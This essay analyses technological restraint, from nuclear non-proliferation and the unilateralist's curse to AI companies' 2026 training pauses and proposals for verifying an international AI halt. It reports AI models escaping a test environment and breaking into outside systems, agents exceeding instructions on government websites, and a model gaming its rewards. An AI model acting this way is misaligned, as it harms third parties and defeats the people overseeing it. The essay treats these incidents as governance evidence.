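Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The lower figure matches *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017), which found that 31 countries had at least explored the idea. Seventeen of them launched a programme, and ten of those acquired weapons they could deliver. About two thirds of the countries that explored the idea had not acquired such weapons by 2017, compared with seven of the seventeen that launched a programme, so it seems to be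 much easier to stop before a programme has started.

Experts had expected many more nuclear powers. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. Three years later President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa is the only country to have given up an arsenal it built itself, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*.

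The United States promised to defend allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. These alliances are the usual explanation for nuclear restraint, but *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) reports evidence from the political scientist Etel Solingen that they matter less than people think. Japan's interest in the bomb did not track the apparent reliability of the American promise. North Korea, Iraq, Israel and Pakistan had superpower commitments and did not renounce the bomb, while Argentina and Brazil gave up their ambitions for other reasons. Solingen thinks governments that depend on trade and foreign investment are less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. Potter finds her evidence intriguing but not conclusive.

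Inspections came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. At first inspectors saw only the materials and sites that governments declared. In the 1990s they learned that Romania, North Korea and Iraq had hidden nuclear work from them, and about 140 countries have since accepted stricter inspections. Potter cites Bleek's finding that members of the treaty are as likely as other countries to start a weapons programme but less likely to finish it. This is consistent with inspections slowing cheats down without changing what governments want.

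But countries choose whether to join the treaty. Potter also reports a statistical study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, who found that countries joined sooner if they had little need for the bomb or would have struggled to build one. So some of the treaty's apparent success reflects countries that would have abstained anyway.

Inspectors' work was also easier because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can make. Governments also enforced the rules. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Only three more countries have acquired the bomb since India's first test in 1974.

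This restraint could still end. *Great Decisions* (2026), an American guide to foreign policy, says countries abstain voluntarily because they feel safer that way. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* reports persistent public support for getting nuclear weapons or sharing an ally's in South Korea, Poland and elsewhere.

### How small chances add up

A simple model shows why the number of capable actors matters. Suppose each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of building a technology in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody builds it in *T* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). If *p* is 1% and *T* is ten years, the chance that all of them abstain is about 60% for five actors and less than 1% for fifty.

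When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p* times *T*. Cutting the number of capable actors to a tenth therefore helps about as much as making each one a tenth as likely to build. This fits the contrast between gene editing and cloning. Both met strong objections, but far more people could edit an embryo than could clone one.

Actors do affect one another, though, and a shared norm can make the simple formula much too pessimistic. Suppose a norm has a 50% chance of deterring everybody completely and a 50% chance of deterring nobody, and that each actor has a 2% chance of building each year if the norm fails. Each actor's average chance of building is still 1% a year, but the chance that all fifty abstain for ten years is now about 50%, because the failures would mostly happen together. If a single prototype is enough for disaster, it is better for failures to cluster,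 since ten prototypes are not much worse than one.

Shared incentives also make actors more likely to stop abstaining at the same time, but they usually raise the average chance that an actor stops. If each of five actors has a 1% chance of stopping each year, the chance that all five abstain for ten years is 60%. If a war or a new missile defence raised each actor's yearly chance to 5% after five years, the chance that all five abstain for the full ten years would fall to about 22%.

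Fear of a rival can have the same effect. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists may well have done the same. When war broke out, he feared Germany was working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which helped to start Britain's project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

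### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if every actor is trying to do what is best for everyone. Suppose several people can each take some action alone, such as releasing a dangerous discovery. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its value to the world, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person then decides the outcome. The more people there are, the more likely someone is to take a harmful action, even if most of them judge it correctly.

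Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

In the model, the true value of the action is *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one person will mistake a harmful action for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Then one person makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

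Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth does it anyway. The startup Make Sunsets is a small real example, since it releases sulfur dioxide from balloons to cool the planet, which many atmospheric scientists consider dangerous. He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos, fits less well because he wanted fame as well as healthy children.

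They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to share information and argue until they agree, much as the scientists who warned about mirror life did. Failing that, each person can require a larger estimated benefit before acting. If the possible values of the action are also normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only when it exceeds 1.

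The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention need every country's consent, so the most pessimistic government can stop them. Conformity can also suppress good ideas. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points out that the original paper's authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The clearest mistake among their historical examples is the release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. The case for conformity is strongest when nobody can undo the action, as with releasing the rabbits or a mirror bacterium.

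### What recurs when restraint lasts

Restraint has usually lasted where the builder had little to gain, as with the giant bombs, human cloning and, for the United States, biological weapons. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since many governments saw real value in them and still went without. They are also the only case in which alliances, export controls, inspections and threats of force worked together for decades.

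Abstention also depended on how many people could build the technology and what they had to lose. The teams best able to clone a human relied on colleagues and funders who would have been appalled by an attempt. Climate scientists likewise kept geoengineering out of the journals for years, though no law required it. Pressure from peers and funders works less well on outsiders, as Make Sunsets showed, and a government can protect its scientists from it, as the Soviet Union did.

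Maas identifies three other features that seem to have helped when actors held back on their own: a long and uncertain path to the finished technology with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. The first two fit Project Pluto and the ten-gigaton bomb, since no customers were waiting for a half-finished version and a few officials could end the work. Restraint on human cloning has lasted without either, since companies sell cloned pets and no single institution controls the technique.

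The danger a technology posed to its own builder also encouraged restraint, though less reliably. It was a reason not to build the gigaton bombs, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from preparing smallpox weapons.

### What so few cases cannot settle

We can't infer from these cases how often restraint succeeds, because Maas and AI Impacts were looking for restraint and so were likely to find it. The table has seven technologies that were probably feasible, counting the two bombs separately. Two of them, human cloning and the ten-gigaton bomb, look deliberately unbuilt. Even if the seven were a random sample, the true share of feasible technologies left unbuilt on purpose could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71% (a 95% confidence interval).

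The cases also cannot show which cause mattered most, because the causes tend to occur together. The giant bombs had few possible builders, good substitutes and little value, and they threatened their owners. Any one of these might have been enough to explain the restraint. No case in the table combines a large private gain with many capable actors, so we cannot tell whether a norm or a treaty would hold under those conditions. The Soviet programme shows that a treaty without inspectors can fail, but not that inspectors would have stopped the programme.

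The cases are not independent either. The American and Soviet governments made most of the military decisions in the same few decades, and one decision often depended on another. The United States, for example, found it easier to give up germ weapons because it was keeping its nuclear ones.

A long period of restraint is weak evidence that it will continue. AI Impacts dates the first scientific proposal for geoengineering to 1974. Thirty years later, the taboo on publishing about it would have looked secure, but Crutzen broke it in 2006.

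## The pauses AI companies made in 2026

Unlike the technologies in the table, frontier AI offers a large private gain to several capable actors. Even so, two leading developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), stopped parts of their own work for safety reasons in 2026. How much restraint these pauses involved depends on what they prevented from being built, and therefore on what counts as a prototype in AI.

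### When a model exists

A company makes a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, usually the largest computation, it adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts text and other data well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company found a model called Mythos Preview gaming its rewards and went back to a copy from three days earlier.

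The best candidate for a prototype is the first set of weights with a new level of capability. It exists once the training run finishes, and often somewhat earlier, whether or not the company releases it. Smaller trial runs are like component tests, and deployment starts when the company's own staff begin using the model.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, whereas an airline that wanted a second Concorde had to buy another aircraft. An AI company can run as many copies of its model as it has chips for, and a thief who gets the weights has the hardest part of the technology.

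A model can also do harm, or help to build its successor, before it is released. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, therefore requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", for any model that reaches Critical, the policy's highest danger level.

A company that delays pretraining also delays the prototype. If it stops reinforcement learning, it still has the pretrained model, though that model is less capable than the one it had planned. If it only withholds a finished model from customers, the prototype exists and the company's researchers can keep using it.

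### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, and Anthropic then found that its own models had entered outside systems without permission during tests. That month AI workers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, where "pacing" means slowing AI development without stopping it. According to press reports collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, the signers wanted the US government to help pace AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

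Right after its incident, OpenAI halted the research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could restart. On 7 August it announced that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which OpenAI defines as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra was not involved in the July break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the safeguards its policy required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

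The fullest account is OpenAI's post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to check whether the new safeguards worked.

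OpenAI used the time to seal off its research computers and to monitor more of what its models did. Staff are now expected to pause the work if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company wrote that the security changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

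OpenAI policed this pause itself. Under its policy, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Two outside testing organisations published analyses of the July incident, but no outsider is known to have confirmed what OpenAI stopped or for how long.

### Anthropic's pauses in spring and summer

Anthropic at first said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. For several weeks after the July incidents, it had shut off its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for models it had not yet released. It had also stopped outside organisations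 from running hacking tests on those models, and briefly stopped its own.

By the time Anthropic publicly disclosed the pause, it had restarted the tests and most of the reinforcement learning, though some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic planned to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incidents.

In April, before anything had gone wrong in public, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of those in use, such as tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Training could have continued during the freeze, and Anthropic did not say that it stopped.

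In the same period Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. These transfers probably cost Anthropic more than the pauses in testing, because they took people off work that brings in customers.

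Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or pausing particular pieces of work, "but neither is stopping".

### September: calls for a slowdown and a second pause

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps, which he summarised in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with such evaluators. The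 other two steps depend on governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also called for a slowdown.

OpenAI paused again within two weeks. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

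This pause was broader than the first. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most powerful models, with no restart date. But OpenAI kept selling its existing models and, according to Le Recul, released a new one, rated "critical" for cybersecurity, four days after announcing the pause.

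Even the length of the second pause is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days. If so, the pause began around 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company confirmed the restart on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training. On those dates, OpenAI had been training again for three weeks before it said so. Le Recul still described the pause as open-ended on 1 October, the day it reportedly ended.

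On 28 September, three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI proposed a rule for itself and other developers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that they should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make these as thorough as the evidence that aviation and nuclear power companies assemble. A company would have to justify continuing a run, which is stricter than OpenAI's approach in July and September, when it waited for a reason to stop.

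### Anthropic delays its next model

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced the only one of these measures that clearly postponed a new frontier model from the beginning. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

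Anthropic continued other research and development while some technical staff moved to work on safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if Chinese companies carried on at full speed, which is a large share for one company to give up. Six weeks is also a short time to solve alignment problems that Anthropic had been working on for years, although it may be long enough to improve computer security.

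The second measure was a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

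Under the rule, Anthropic can still use the new model for other purposes and keep improving its successors with older models, so it loses less than 14 days of progress. Suppose researchers would work *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 14/*s* days with the new one, so they lose 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. That is about three days if the new model makes them 25% faster, and seven if it makes them twice as fast. The wait would matter most if models began to produce better successors within days, because no model could help build the next until two weeks after its own training.

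Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, thought the offer was tiny. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumed for the sake of argument that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level once self-improvement took off. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be at most 84 days. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

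Amodei wants a longer wait for everyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to at most 12 to 18 months over Häggström's six generations. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

### The other developers

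Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese laboratories do not seem to have announced comparable pauses as of early December 2026. Some of them may have paused work without saying so, as Anthropic did in the summer. Axios reported in August that every major AI laboratory had disclosed recent cyber incidents and that all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing".

If the other companies did carry on, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic delayed the frontier by less time than they lasted, because rivals could catch up in the meantime. It is too early to tell whether those rivals will copy Anthropic's November delay. Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

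Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that this is a good bargain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety, which encourages others to race too. He considers the safety standard it is leading them towards "woefully inadequate".

### Why the pauses were short

Anthropic says it has not slowed further on its own because less careful companies would take the lead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 revision of the company's safety policy, lays out the reasoning that a company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used illustrative numbers to argue that stopping alone is a bad bet if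 things have an 80% chance of going well with your company in the lead and only a 60% chance with any other.

The argument is valid within limits, but any company that considers itself the most careful can use it, so it can be as self-fulfilling as Norbert Wiener's. It still allows pauses short enough for the company to keep its position, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose pauses of that kind. The two OpenAI training pauses with reported lengths total 25 days.

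A company that sets its own rules for when to stop also has an incentive not to find that it should stop. Anthropic gave this as one reason for revising its old policy, under which declaring that a model had reached a higher level of capability could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is some evidence against this worry, since the company issued a warning based on preliminary results and accepted the delay that followed.

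### Were the companies helping themselves?

The pauses also partly served the companies' interests. A developer whose models have just broken into other people's computers has good business reasons to stop and fix the problem. Stolen weights would be a commercial disaster for Anthropic as well as a danger to the public. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that a reputation for caution attracts staff. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a company calling for legal limits on everyone, and such a company may hope the limits will bind its rivals more tightly.

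Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, to $98.85, Parekh reports. The company had gone public only eleven days earlier at $83 a share, and the shares had fallen below that price the week before the essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of investors' motives, and they may have reacted to other parts of the announcement. But the rise suggests that they did not expect a six-week delay to do the company much harm.

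Self-interest doesn't make the pauses insincere, and Nixon also had selfish reasons for giving up germ weapons. But it does limit how far one can extrapolate from the pauses. These companies paused when pausing protected their systems, their reputations or their competitive position, and none is yet known to have abandoned a model that it expected to put it well ahead.

Some readers suspected that Anthropic's delay was not a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. But several scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans and kept quiet. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to see whether pretraining has started, but to judge whether the delay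 slowed the company down, they would also need its original schedule and a record of how it used its chips between November and January.

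## How an international halt would be checked and enforced

Rival governments would hardly accept a halt that each policed for itself, as OpenAI did with its first pause, because each would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. One of the most detailed plans for checking a halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Its leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods.

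Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

### How much training the draft allows

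The draft limits compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to check the code and then approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP.

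DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the main cap. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low partly to allow for better algorithms.

The caps are easier to picture in terms of chips. The draft measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic often used for training. Training keeps a chip busy perhaps half the time, so it averages just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take one chip about 11,700 days, and *n* chips 11,700/*n* days.

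Countries would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and keep it at a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the caps, and when the authorities would be expected to have found them under the draft's plan.

| H100s or equivalent | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Found by |
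|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The last two columns nearly match, so the authorities would find each cluster just before it could break the main cap, with almost no margin for delay. At 2025 prices, the 1,000 chips that could break the cap in 12 days would cost about $31 million, which many companies and most governments could afford.

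The cap on further training has a larger gap. Sixteen chips, which nobody has to register, would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. To stop someone who downloaded a powerful model from secretly improving it, the draft would depend on the law and on informers rather than on counting chips.

### What inspectors could watch

Chip factories are the easiest place to start checking a halt. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there as well.

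Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can detect their substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Sixteen chips use only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Since a government might hide a data centre inside another facility that uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, they suggest visiting such facilities.

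Inspectors who found chips would still need to work out what they were being used for. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, or rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

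Chips that securely report their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think they would take two to five years to develop. Until then, Scher and colleagues want inspectors at the sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspection would be enough. The US and China would station inspectors inside each other's AI companies to question staff and read the messages, code and computing logs that the companies already keep. Companies would lose trade secrets, but the article argues that foreign spies can already steal most of them.

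That would work well at companies known to both governments. To rule out hidden developers, inspectors would still have to account for the world's chips and get into military sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to check AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

It is harder to check whether a finished model is helping to design its successor. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. A year later Anthropic was worried enough to keep each new frontier model out of this kind of research for 14 days, so this part of the draft already looks dated.

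Whistleblowers could reveal what satellites and power meters miss. The draft would cancel secrecy agreements that stop people reporting violations, and it would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A secret AI project would need researchers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. But the Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff.

### Limits on research

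Capping compute is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less of it. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

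Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. Governments could interview these people, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

The line is also much less clear than a FLOP threshold, so it does badly on the clarity test that Devaraj and colleagues set for limits on mirror life. A method that helps a model read medical scans might also make general-purpose models cheaper to train, and experts could disagree in good faith about whether to forbid it. The draft leaves such cases to a technical body whose decisions either the United States or China could veto.

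### Inspections and force

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could then ask for a challenge inspection, which the suspected country would have to allow within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than twenty of these inspections a year.

The coalition's executive council would have to approve each challenge inspection unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint about its germ weapons. To compensate, the draft gives both countries all the data the coalition collects and lets each gather its own intelligence.

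If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could hack, seize or bomb the equipment. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries outside the treaty could face the same measures. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

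Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat of force is much more believable against weaker countries. For China and the United States, the draft's commentary suggests optional devices such as switches that would let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Those might deter cheating at registered sites, but not at secret ones.

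### Plan A and the domestic options

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a deal to slow AI and later pause it. In its scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

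MIRI would freeze frontier AI capabilities, whereas Plan A would let both countries raise a shared ceiling on them. The countries would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI matched the best human minds, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. One reason not to wait longer is that treaties break down. Astral Codex Ten points out that the American and Russian agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years.

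The two plans also take opposite approaches to publishing research. MIRI would forbid researchers to publish prohibited work. Plan A would require AI companies to make their research public, so that neither side could hide a breakthrough. It would rely on growth in compute while trying to slow progress in algorithms. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the research community might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence on modest hardware. Another commenter argued that secrecy has a problem too, because if officials from both countries sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such an algorithm and each could run it secretly.

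Plan A may be harder to agree on than to verify. China might like it because Chinese companies would get American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions the United States is most likely to refuse, while China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. MIRI's draft has the same difficulty because, as MIRI admits, the United States would lose its lead.

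A country could also begin alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four measures for the United States:

- A temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that companies would have to publish. That would leave 5% for everything else.
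- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training.
- A limit on risk, which outside assessors would estimate. The example they give is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which compounds to about 11% a year.

The first would be the quickest to introduce. Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth the best in theory but the hardest to run well, because risk estimates are subjective. Their example is also surprisingly lax, given that Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. All four would apply only to American companies, although slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

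### What would escape the limits

Suppose training a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times MIRI's cap. Nobody knows the real figure, but this one allows a rough comparison of the leaks.

Better algorithms are the most predictable threat to the halt's compute limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the cap could produce the dangerous model after 6.3 years, because the compute needed would have fallen about a thousandfold. The limit on unregistered clusters would weaken even sooner. To remain as strict, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half.

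Progress can also come in jumps. The same group estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery would take 1.8 years off the 6.3. But if a research ban slowed the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the cap would hold for about 17 years. The research ban therefore matters about as much as the cap, although it would be much harder to check.

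Chips already sold are the most urgent enforcement problem. MIRI's draft estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a government could gather 100,000 of them at one hidden site, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. A site that large would be hard to hide, but one with 1,000 chips might escape notice. In a year, those 1,000 chips could do 31 times the training the cap allows, which would bring the dangerous model forward by about three years.

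Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's forecasters expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The untraced 1.5% would still be a lot of chips, because the total stock is large. They would wear out within several years, and their owner would struggle to replace them. Even so, if half of them failed every three years while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the surviving chips together would become 2.4 times as useful each year.

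Small clusters could also work together. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. Even if the slow connections between them wasted 90% of their capacity, the sites could still do five times the capped amount in a year and bring the dangerous model forward by a year and a half. The draft forbids linking clusters like this, but enforcing the ban would require someone to notice the purchases or the traffic between the sites.

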